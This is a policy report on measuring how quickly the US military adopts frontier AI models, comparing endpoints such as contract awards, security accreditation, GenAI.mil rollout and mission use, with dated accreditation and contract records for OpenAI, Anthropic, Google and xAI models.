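# Availability, accreditation and mission use in measuring military adoption of frontier AI

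## What lies between a model's release and its military use

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Private companies build them, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are the best-known American ones. When a company releases a new model, most people can try it online the same day, but soldiers usually cannot use it at work. The military first has to buy the model, decide that the system running it will not leak what people type into it, connect it to a military network and hand out accounts. Then someone has to find a use for it. These steps can take weeks or years, and they do not always come in that order.

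Measuring how fast an army adopts AI means measuring a lag, the time from a start to an endpoint. The start is usually the model's public release. Officials and journalists use different endpoints, often without saying which. The choice of start also affects the result. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the US military got its own version for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. The lag for the product is therefore 45 months. But OpenAI replaces the models behind ChatGPT every few months, so the lag for whichever model the military version ran on is probably far shorter.

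Most of the public evidence is American and concerns the Department of Defense. In September 2025 President Trump revived the name "Department of War" as a "secondary title" for correspondence, ceremonies and other non-statutory uses, through Executive Order 14347, printed in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). The legal name remains "Department of Defense" until Congress changes it. The House voted 216 to 212 for the change in July 2026 and a Senate committee also backed it, but it was still not law in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026). This report therefore uses "Department of Defense", or "the Pentagon" for short, but cites the department's own documents under the name on their letterhead.

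The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is responsible for spreading AI within the department. Four organizations merged to form it, and it began initial operations by 1 February 2022, according to the DoD Inspector General (2024). It leads on AI strategy and policy and works to remove barriers to adoption elsewhere in the department. According to the CDAO's history page, its predecessors include the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service, and in 2025 it moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's technology chief.

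### Five endpoints

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March. The dates below are invented, but people commonly use the events as end points when they measure the time from release to military adoption.

On 10 March the Pentagon signs a contract for the model, a step called the contract award. The company's engineers can now start work on a military version, and a unit can ask for it, but no soldier can access it yet.

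On 25 March an official accepts the security risk of running the system with data of a certain sensitivity. This step is accreditation, and in practice it requires decisions by more than one body. An analyst may then enter data of that sensitivity into the model once they have access to it.

On 5 April, two hundred staff officers at one headquarters get trial accounts. With this pilot access, only those officers can open the model at their desks and try it on their own work.

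On 1 June the model appears on a website that the whole department can reach. This stage is enterprise rollout. The main American example is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI site, which opened in December 2025. A clerk or a mechanic can now log in without belonging to a selected unit.

On 1 October an intelligence cell uses the model to sort reports for a real operation. This is mission use. The unit has made the model part of its work, so an analyst can pass the model's output to a commander who will act on it.

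For this one model, the lag from release is 9 days to the contract, 24 to accreditation, 35 to the pilot, 92 to the rollout and 214 to mission use. All five figures are correct, so a writer could truthfully report the time to adoption as 9 days or 214.

The steps between a model's release and its military use do not always happen in order. A contract may cover any model a company releases during its term, in which case the award comes before the model's release and the lag from release to award is negative. Accreditation can also come before a finished contract. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks (Department of War, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that all eight had approval for those networks, though a Pentagon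 spokesperson said that some were on contract and others were still settling the details. If "approval" there meant a formal security decision, some of these companies had it before they had a finished contract. Even with the agreements announced, it was not clear how the department would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

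Pilot access and enterprise rollout are both kinds of availability, meaning that some military users can open the model on an approved network, whether or not they do. Showing that they use it requires separate evidence. The Pentagon describes GenAI.mil as open to about three million people. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer put the number of users in a single week at more than two million. That is a high share for workplace software, but up to a million people with access did not log in that week.

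A count of users also doesn't show what they used the model for. A sergeant who has the model tidy up an award citation is a user, and so is a planner who has it compare two routes for a convoy, but only the planner's work is mission use. Access alone is not enough to produce some mission use, because units also need people to help them change how they work. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes the Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force, which goes to units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to rework their procedures around the tool.

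### Networks and the data they carry

Each of these events can happen on one military network and not on another. The Pentagon separates its networks by classification level. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, including email, and gives protected access to the public internet. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret. JWICS, which intelligence staff use most, carries Top Secret information. A planner who can open a model on NIPRNet cannot paste a Secret order into it, and cannot use the model for Secret work unless there is also a copy on SIPRNet.

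For cloud services, which is how most frontier models reach the department, the Pentagon grades data by impact level, or IL. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network infrastructure, sets the levels out in DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025):

| Impact level | Data it covers | How the cloud connects |
|---|---|---|
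| IL2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control | Over the provider's ordinary internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Through the Pentagon's own security gateway |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | Through the Pentagon's own security gateway |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Government-only cloud, standing alone or joined to a Secret network |

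Controlled unclassified information is material that is not secret but the government must still protect, such as personnel files or some technical drawings. National security systems support intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The level numbers skip 1 and 3 because DISA folded level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

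DISA's scale stops at Secret, and its guide leaves missions above that to other rules. Officials still use "IL7" for work above Secret, a term that Breaking Defense called semi-official. A headline about a model reaching IL7 therefore refers to a level that DISA has not publicly defined, unlike IL5.

An impact level describes a cloud environment and the data allowed in it, not the model's quality or how far anyone trusts its answers. The same model can run at IL5 for a logistics office and be unavailable at IL6, where a targeting cell works. A lag to accreditation or rollout therefore means little without the level, because one model can have a short lag at IL5 and a very long one at IL6.

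### The 30-day goal

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of the defense agencies a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The memo is built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which range from drone swarms to GenAI.mil, and a paragraph headed "AI Model Parity" addresses the lag between a model's release and its military use. In it Hegseth complains that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. He directs the CDAO to set up a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and he makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

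The goal is thus also a criterion for choosing suppliers. The law firm Holland & Knight told defense contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the goal could make the choice between bidders depend more on how often a company updates its product. Hegseth also gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made those a primary criterion as well.

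He also ordered the CDAO to track "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for the seven projects, and to report on them every month to the deputy secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. For the wider effort, the CDAO must measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and the department is to rely mainly on those results when deciding which tools get more money and which to drop. Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX in Texas, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley to head the CDAO and gave the office 30 days to define the velocity metrics, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

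Hegseth does not define "deployed" anywhere in the memo's public text. He does not say which network, group of users or security decision would count. He mentions authorizations to operate, the security approvals a system needs before it runs, in another paragraph, as one of several "blockers" to remove. The omission matters because "deployed" could refer to several different events, and the measured time to deployment depends on which one is meant.

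One reading puts the duty on the company. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) says vendors must be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days. The CDAO is to arrange a schedule that "enables" deployment, and a buyer comparing bids can judge only what a bidder is able to do, since nothing has been installed yet. On this reading, a company could meet the standard before any soldier had an account.

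The sentences around the goal suggest that it refers to a later stage. Hegseth wants the newest models "deployed for our warfighters" and updated "across all echelons", and elsewhere in the memo he describes GenAI.mil as putting models directly in the hands of three million people. That sounds like availability, and probably enterprise rollout. If so, it is still unclear which networks the goal covers. The memo says GenAI.mil serves "all classification levels", and in Texas Hegseth promised leading models on every unclassified and classified network "very soon". A model that reached IL5 in three weeks and SIPRNet in five months would be on time if the goal covers only IL5, but four months late if it also covers SIPRNet.

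Mission use is the least likely meaning of "deployed". Hegseth asks for usage and mission impact under separate metrics, which would make little sense if "deployed" already included them. Thirty days would also be oddly short for a unit to rebuild its planning around a new model, when the seven projects in the memo have six months just to reach a first demonstration with users.

The other terms are also loose. "The latest models" could mean the newest model from every supplier or from any one of them, and the second is much easier to achieve. "Public release" could mean a limited preview or general sale, which are sometimes weeks apart. The CDAO may have settled these points in its agreements with the companies. The memo also has a classified annex, but Hegseth describes the annexes as covering special initiatives, so they are unlikely to contain a definition that every supplier would need.

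For the invented model released on 1 March, the Pentagon would have met the goal if "deployed" means contracted (9 days) or accredited (24 days), but missed it if "deployed" means open to a pilot group (35 days) or to the whole department (92 days). Nobody can judge the department's real performance against the goal without first choosing one of these definitions.

The CDAO's own list of achievements for 2026 uses different measures for different projects, so it does not settle which one to use. For GenAI.mil, the CDAO reports one million unique active users and nearly 40 million prompts, which are measures of use. For Swarm Forge, the drone project, it reports 90 days from development to "fielded use with trained operators". For Agent Network, which builds AI agents for battle management, the milestone is deploying a first set of targeting agents within a year. None of these figures measures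 the time from a model's public release.

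## Contract awards

Contract awards are easier to date than the other four endpoints. The Pentagon publishes lists of its larger awards, and an entry usually gives the company, the sum, the expected completion date and the office in charge. The entry shows that the government and a company had reached an agreement by a certain day and roughly how much the government might spend, but not whether work has started.

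### Prototype agreements

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI one large award each. Each was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without following all the rules that govern traditional contracts. People still call these agreements contracts, and the Pentagon lists them alongside traditional contracts.

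The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists contracts for both military hardware and frontier AI. L3Harris, a defense manufacturer, is to deliver 31 sets of bomb racks for the P-8A aircraft by March 2030 for $34,440,103, and an inspector can verify the delivery by counting them. Anthropic is to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and for the department's general business. Anthropic's entry doesn't specify a model, a network or a number of users, so a demonstration to a few officials might satisfy it.

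If a prototype succeeds, the department can order it on a larger scale through either a second other transaction agreement, for production, or a standard contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying. The production award would be better evidence of adoption than the prototype award, but the department cannot reliably connect the two. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department obligated over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 and does not know to what extent they led to production. GAO counted $2 billion in production agreements that year. The department does not track standard contracts that grew out of prototypes, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of prototypes reached production.

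### Ceilings and obligations

OpenAI received the first award, on 16 June 2025. The Pentagon's notice listed a value of $200 million and an expected completion date of July 2026. The $200 million is the most the agreement may pay. At signing, the government obligated (committed) $1,999,998, about 1 percent of that ceiling.

A small first obligation is common in ordinary contracts too. The July list includes a $419 million contract with KTH Services to maintain Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, for which the Air Force initially obligated $301,308, less than a tenth of 1 percent. Under a contract of that type, the military places orders over several years and commits money with each one. The gap between the contract's value and its first obligation therefore shows little, and later obligations are more informative.

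OpenAI's award had barely grown by 31 March 2026, more than nine months into the agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on a site that republishes federal award records, lists a total of $1,999,999, one dollar more than at signing, and an end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The extra dollar was probably bookkeeping for a change to the agreement. HigherGov also lists $1,999,999 as the most the award could be worth and marks it "100% Funded", meaning all of that money has been committed. Researchers would get a contract value a hundred times larger from the Pentagon's notice than from this record.

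The award's short schedule looked promising at first. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* called it a stark contrast to other big technology contracts, which often run for many years and guarantee only a small part of their headline value. Based on the record up to March 2026, OpenAI's agreement had come to closely resemble those contracts.

In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". The command obligated the full amount, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

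Journalists often treat a contract's ceiling as income. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026 over limits on military use of its models, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had lost a $200 million contract and compared that sum with yearly revenue of at least $18 billion. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon had obligated $1,999,998 under the contract in August 2025, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*.

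### The four awards of 2025

The CDAO announced the whole group on 14 July 2025. Each company's award has a $200 million ceiling, and the CDAO described the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision (CDAO, 2025). The notices for the three new awards list the same ceiling, first obligation and expected completion date as OpenAI's.

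The CDAO named xAI as the fourth company, but the official list has no entry under that name. It does list AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, with the next agreement number after Anthropic's. xAI apparently signed under that name, so a search of the notices for "xAI" would find no award. The notices gave July 2026 as the expected end of the work, but by August 2025 the spending records for Anthropic and for AIQ Phase, the latter in HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, gave an end date of July 2027. Anthropic also described its agreement as lasting two years.

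The parties also described the award's purpose differently. OpenAI (2025) called it a "pilot program" to help with administrative work, such as health care for service members and their families, and with cyber defense. The Pentagon's notice mentioned warfighting first. June 2025, as a date for the military's adoption of OpenAI's models, could therefore mark either a trial of office software or the beginning of AI for combat.

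Some military users already had frontier models before the companies signed their contracts. In the same July announcement, the CDAO said it was giving the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense access to many of the latest models through an Army workspace. The rest of the department could use models built into its data platforms. Anthropic's head of public sector said the company's earliest federal deployments, in national security, had begun more than a year before. Measuring the lag to July 2025 would therefore overstate it for these users.

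### What the contract papers contain

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) gives the fullest public account of what the Pentagon bought. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the four agreements of 2025 and later amendments.

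The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" and to provide access to their best language models. They must also give the Pentagon briefings on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, comments on its AI strategy, tabletop exercises that simulate real situations, and forecasts of the risks their next models might pose. Google is also to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon may give the companies test data and briefings on its missions and plans.

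Most of these deliverables are meetings and documents, which a company can provide without installing anything on a military network. None of the deliverables The Intercept describes is a working system due by a specific date. The redacted passages may include one, since the government blacked out deliverables added by amendments.

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI and the government signed a document accepting an expanded version of the prototype agreement, labeled "P00003", but its terms are in dispute. The copy the Pentagon released calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom turns down requests. OpenAI said that this copy was an early draft and that the company had rejected the clause. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed the text was the signed contract,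 then said hours later to disregard the confirmation.

### Agreements for classified networks

In early 2026 the Pentagon sought follow-up agreements to put the companies' models on classified networks. OpenAI's agreement is the best documented, but it still has several possible dates. The Intercept obtained an amended contract dated 27 February, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, gives the same date for the agreement. On 2 March OpenAI published extra language against domestic surveillance. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to the change but had not formally signed it. On 1 May the Pentagon named OpenAI again, among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. The earliest and latest of these dates are 63 days apart, more than twice the time Hegseth allows for deploying a new model.

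OpenAI announced an intention, though a fairly concrete one. It described a system that would run only in the cloud, with its own safety controls and security-cleared engineers. The February amendment allows those engineers to work at combatant commands, so the parties were preparing for real use, not just demonstrations. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement, so this one would not count as department-wide adoption.

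xAI reached its own agreement in February, according to a July letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* described it as a deal for xAI's chatbot, Grok, to start operating on classified systems. That too was an intention. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and the agreement of 1 May is in SpaceX's name.

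The May announcement described future deployment for all eight companies. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities". The department did not say when the models would be available or disclose any payments, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) pointed out. The usage figures in the release, including 1.3 million people, come from GenAI.mil, which was then an unclassified platform. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), the department had already deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX for military scenarios, and the new agreements extended them to everyday work. The official release does not distinguish these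 two companies from the other six.

The eight companies do not all supply the same thing. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, so a deal with either may bring computing capacity but no new model. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote in July, so it had no release date from which to measure a lag.

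By September at least two of the eight had running systems. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers. All the work on Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Two weeks later, however, his deputy, James Mazol, said the department was "going to" spread frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Both officials can be right, because the models were running inside one program on classified networks while access for everyone else on those networks was still planned.

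OpenAI's spending record showed only a one-dollar increase up to the end of March, yet ChatGPT was in use in Maven within the next few months. The money may pass through Palantir or a cloud provider and appear under their names, or OpenAI may be absorbing some of the cost. Obligations can therefore understate adoption, while contract ceilings can overstate it.

### When the price is a dollar

If contracts were the main obstacle, removing the price and the negotiation should have brought frontier models to the military quickly. The government came close to testing this in 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, arranged cheap access for all of them under its OneGov program. GSA offered Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). By late September, OpenAI was also charging $1, Google 47 cents and xAI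 42 cents, and Meta's Llama models were free (Fortune, 2025). xAI's price applied to each organization and ran until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

An agency could now get a Grok license for 42 cents, on terms that the GSA had already negotiated. If the lag were measured to the contract, it would be close to zero for any agency that took up the offer. Yet the Pentagon announced Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil only in August 2026, 11 months after the 42-cent price took effect. The offers are an imperfect test because a 42-cent license does not pay for a secure copy of the model on a military network, or for the staff to run it. But the contract is a poor endpoint for the same reason, since most of the remaining work begins after the price is settled.

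### The case for and against the contract as endpoint

Unlike the other endpoints, a contract award is a dated legal act that outsiders can check without relying on what a company or an official says about usage. The four awards of 2025 are unusually easy to compare because the Pentagon described them in nearly identical words and gave them the same ceiling. Contracts also allow some comparison between countries, since China's military publishes procurement notices too.

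These advantages are much weaker for the 2026 agreements, which matter more for military operations. Some of the eight companies were still settling details when the Pentagon announced the agreements. Warren complained that the department had told Congress nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use", and asked for the full text by 20 July. For the classified agreements, the public record consists mostly of press releases and documents that had to be disclosed in a court case.

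The stronger objection to using awards as a measure of adoption is that they measure intent. The Pentagon gave Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling and the same first obligation on the same day, but Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil before Grok. Dating adoption by the award gives both companies the same date and misses the difference in when soldiers could use each model there.

An award also is not tied to a particular model. The 2025 notices mention no model, so there is no obvious release date from which to measure the lag. The versions of ChatGPT that Maven's users were comparing in September 2026 probably came out after OpenAI signed in June 2025, so the lag from their release to the award would be negative.

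Contracts are most misleading as a measure of adoption in Anthropic's case. The company refused the follow-up agreement for classified networks, but Claude was already running on them because Palantir had built it into Maven. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". A table of classified-network agreements would leave out the model that the military depended on most.

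An award date is more useful as the start of an adoption lag than as its end. OpenAI signed on 16 June 2025, and Tucker reported ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, 441 days later. This lag excludes the time before the Pentagon decided to buy and covers only the time it and OpenAI needed to make ChatGPT available to users.

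## Security accreditation

The security testing that Tucker described before ChatGPT was added to GenAI.mil is the kind of work that leads to accreditation. Accreditation is harder to date than a contract because different officials approve the cloud, the AI service running on it and the military system that uses the service. Outsiders learn of these decisions mostly from what companies choose to announce.

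### The chain of approvals

Accreditation usually starts with a civilian program, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews cloud services in a standard way so that agencies can reuse the results. An independent assessor checks each service against a list of controls, which are specific safeguards such as encryption, logging or limits on who can reach a server. Until 2026 FedRAMP graded services as Low, Moderate or High. Each agency still has to make its own decision about risk, but FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says far too many people mistook a FedRAMP authorization for acceptance of risk across the government.

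A cloud provider also needs a provisional authorization from DISA to handle military data above IL2. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) outlines two routes. A provider can build on an existing FedRAMP authorization. If it has none, it can hire an independent assessor, and DISA then validates the assessor's results along with ten general readiness requirements.

On either route the provider needs a sponsor, a military office that wants the service and files the request. DISA checks that the security documents are complete and convenes a joint team that includes its own assessors, the sponsor's analysts, the provider and the independent assessor. The team approves a test plan, which the independent assessor carries out. The team reviews the results while the provider fixes problems and retests. DISA drafts a recommendation, a security working group comments on it, and DISA's authorizing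 official decides. The sponsor must provide at least two analysts for the review, and DISA warns that inexperienced ones will prolong it. The time to accreditation therefore depends partly on how many experienced analysts the sponsor can spare.

A provisional authorization has an expiry date and often conditions. The provider must fix newly found weaknesses within 30, 90 or 180 days to keep the authorization. DISA defines it as a "pre-acquisition" approval, so a service can receive it before there is any military contract to use the service.

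DISA's official judges the risk of the cloud service in general, and the resulting authorization does not by itself let anyone use it. An organization that wants to use the service also needs an authorization to operate (ATO) from its own authorizing official, who judges the risk to that organization's mission. This official reads the assessor's results and the list of unfixed weaknesses, orders more tests if necessary and accepts the remaining risk, sometimes with restrictions. The organization must also register its copy of the service and get two further permissions before it can connect to a military network.

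An ATO covers one system. The Air Force has a generative AI tool called eJARVIS that answers questions about energy and utilities on its bases. It cleared the tool for IL4 data in May 2024 and later gave it an ATO at IL5, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA’s eJARVIS*. The IL5 ATO let staff analyze more sensitive data with it, but did not clear any other Air Force program that uses a language model.

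DISA's scale does not cover Top Secret systems, for which cloud providers must satisfy a separate rule of the intelligence agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503). On 16 January 2025, Microsoft announced ICD 503 authorization for Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud (*Unlocking new possibilities*, 2025). DISA authorized the service for Secret data, at IL6, only in early February (Phillips, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, 2025). Because the service was cleared for Top Secret before Secret, a Top Secret clearance does not prove that a model is cleared for lower levels.

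### Reciprocity between offices

Reciprocity makes the chain far shorter by letting one office accept another's security assessment instead of repeating it. In August 2019, DISA issued a blanket authorization that let military offices put IL2 data on any cloud service with a FedRAMP Moderate authorization, without a separate written approval. DISA said this would cut steps for both the offices and the companies. In the FedRAMP Authorization Act of late 2022, Congress told agencies across the government to lean toward accepting products that already had an authorization, though agencies may still ask for more, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told the outlet that the obstacle was partly cultural: "We need to trust one another."

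Above IL2, military offices do much less of this. DISA gave Google Cloud a provisional authorization at IL5 in 2022. Google later announced an ATO at IL4 and IL5 for Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud program. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* listed the ATO as a separate achievement. DISA's authorization allowed the Air Force to make its own decision but did not replace that decision.

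Courtney (2026) estimates in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that ATOs in the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, gives no data for the estimate, but it fits the report in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) that the Army's process "often stretches on for months". Courtney adds that an Army ATO for the office network does not carry over to equipment in the field, so each setting needs its own assessment.

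A single department-wide platform avoids part of this problem. If everyone uses GenAI.mil, the department can accredit one system instead of asking hundreds of offices to accredit their own. A unit that wants the model inside its own software still has to go through the accreditation chain.

### What a model inherits from its cloud

A frontier model usually reaches the military inside a cloud that DISA has already approved, and it inherits most of that cloud's accreditation. The provider has shown how it guards its buildings, screens its staff, encrypts stored data and logs access, and that evidence applies to anything that runs on the cloud. The provider keeps the evidence in eMASS, the Pentagon's online record of security controls. A military office that builds on the cloud can link its own controls to the provider's instead of proving them again. The office is then responsible only for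 what it controls, such as who gets an account and what data they enter. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells its government cloud, GovCloud, on this basis, promising that compliance is "inherited, not rebuilt".

Accreditation involves three layers, the cloud, the AI service and the model, and each can have its own date. DISA gave Microsoft's Azure Government cloud an IL5 authorization in 2017, according to Anderson (2024), *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5*. DISA had added the Azure OpenAI service to that authorization by 3 September 2024, when Anderson announced it. The provider can sometimes replace the model without asking for a new authorization of the service.

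Similarly, Google announced its IL5 authorization in December 2022 (Palmer and Manfra, 2022, *Announcing Google Cloud support for Impact Level 5 (IL5) workloads*), a year before it released the first Gemini model. The date of that announcement is therefore not the date Gemini was accredited.

Models on Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, do not inherit its security accreditation. Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, reached FedRAMP High on 1 August 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024). The first Claude models on it gained approval at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 almost ten months later, on 23 May 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). AWS approves models on Bedrock by name and keeps a public list of them.

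Some features are authorized later than the model they belong to. Google offers connectors that let Gemini search a customer's files in other companies' software. According to Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, the connectors that query those files live were within its FedRAMP High authorization while their IL5 authorization was still pending. An office cleared to use Gemini at IL5 could therefore have the model without these connectors. The authorization also requires customers to use Google's Assured Workloads controls and pay for a higher tier of support, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*.

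Inheritance also makes the Pentagon's 30-day goal more realistic for some suppliers than for others. A supplier new to the department has to go through the whole chain, and 30 days is at most a third of the time Courtney estimates for the ATO alone. A supplier already inside an accredited cloud may only need to add a model to a service that officials have approved. The goal therefore favors companies whose models already run on Azure, Amazon or Google government clouds.

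### The dated record

DISA keeps a services catalog on a site that requires a military identity card, so the public accreditation dates come mostly from company blogs. These announcements are not always reliable, since companies sometimes revise them or contradict themselves.

Azure OpenAI has the fullest accreditation record and the clearest contradiction in its dates. On 12 August 2024, Microsoft announced in *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) that the service, including GPT-4o, had reached FedRAMP High. On 3 September it updated the post to add IL4 and IL5, so the page now shows all three approvals under the August date. In April 2025 Douglas Phillips, the Microsoft executive who made the announcement, dated the FedRAMP approval to September 2024. August is the better date because Microsoft published the announcement then. DISA granted the IL6 approval in early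 February 2025, but Microsoft didn't announce it until 16 April, so a record built from announcement dates would place it more than two months late.

AWS announced the approval for Claude on its cloud on 23 May 2025, and Anthropic announced it on 11 June in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). A researcher who relied on Anthropic's date instead of AWS's would be 19 days late, a long delay for a 30-day goal.

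Google's services were accredited at different times. Vertex AI reached FedRAMP High for generative AI on 20 March 2025, according to Gupta and Rison (2025) in *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High*. In May, Google's air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to the public internet, reached IL6, as Palmer (2025) announced. On 9 December 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini for Government would run at IL5 on GenAI.mil, the department's main platform. The version that opened there was cleared for that level, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

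The date OpenAI's models reached IL5 depends on the host. They reached it through Azure in September 2024 and on Amazon's cloud on 25 June 2026 (AWS, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). AWS (2026) identified the main model as GPT-5.4 in a newsletter that month. OpenAI also sought FedRAMP authorization under its own name, and on 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, with GPT-5.5 included. On 31 August 2026, the Department of War announced the launch of ChatGPT Mil, a separate version for GenAI.mil, and Grok for Government, from xAI's successor Starshield AI. It described both as already accredited at IL5.

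Both products had been planned for months. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave the Pentagon's target in December 2025, which was to have Grok at IL5 on the platform in early 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT for the platform in February, and in June Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* still put its IL5 certification in the future. The launch releases set only a latest possible date for the accreditation, which might have been granted days or weeks earlier.

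The last Azure entry, unlike the earlier ones, records only availability. On 15 January 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) announced that GPT-5.2, the company's newest OpenAI model, was available in its Secret and Top Secret clouds. The announcement did not mention any new authorization, which suggests that the model was covered by the approvals from a year earlier.

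The table gives announcement dates, except where it notes another.

| Date | Service and models | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Dec 2022 | Google Cloud, before Gemini | IL5 | Palmer and Manfra |
| 1 Aug 2024 | Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP High | AWS |
| 12 Aug 2024 | Azure OpenAI, with GPT-4o | FedRAMP High | Microsoft |
| 3 Sept 2024 | Azure OpenAI, with GPT-4o | IL4 and IL5 | Anderson |
| 16 Jan 2025 | Azure OpenAI, with GPT-4o | Top Secret (ICD 503) | Microsoft |
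| Early Feb 2025 (date of decision) | Azure OpenAI | IL6 | Phillips |
| 20 Mar 2025 | Generative AI on Google's Vertex AI | FedRAMP High | Gupta and Rison |
| 23 May 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | AWS |
| 28 May 2025 | Google's air-gapped cloud | IL6 | Palmer |
| 9 Dec 2025 | Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Google Cloud |
| 15 Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 on Azure | Available in Secret and Top Secret clouds | Microsoft |
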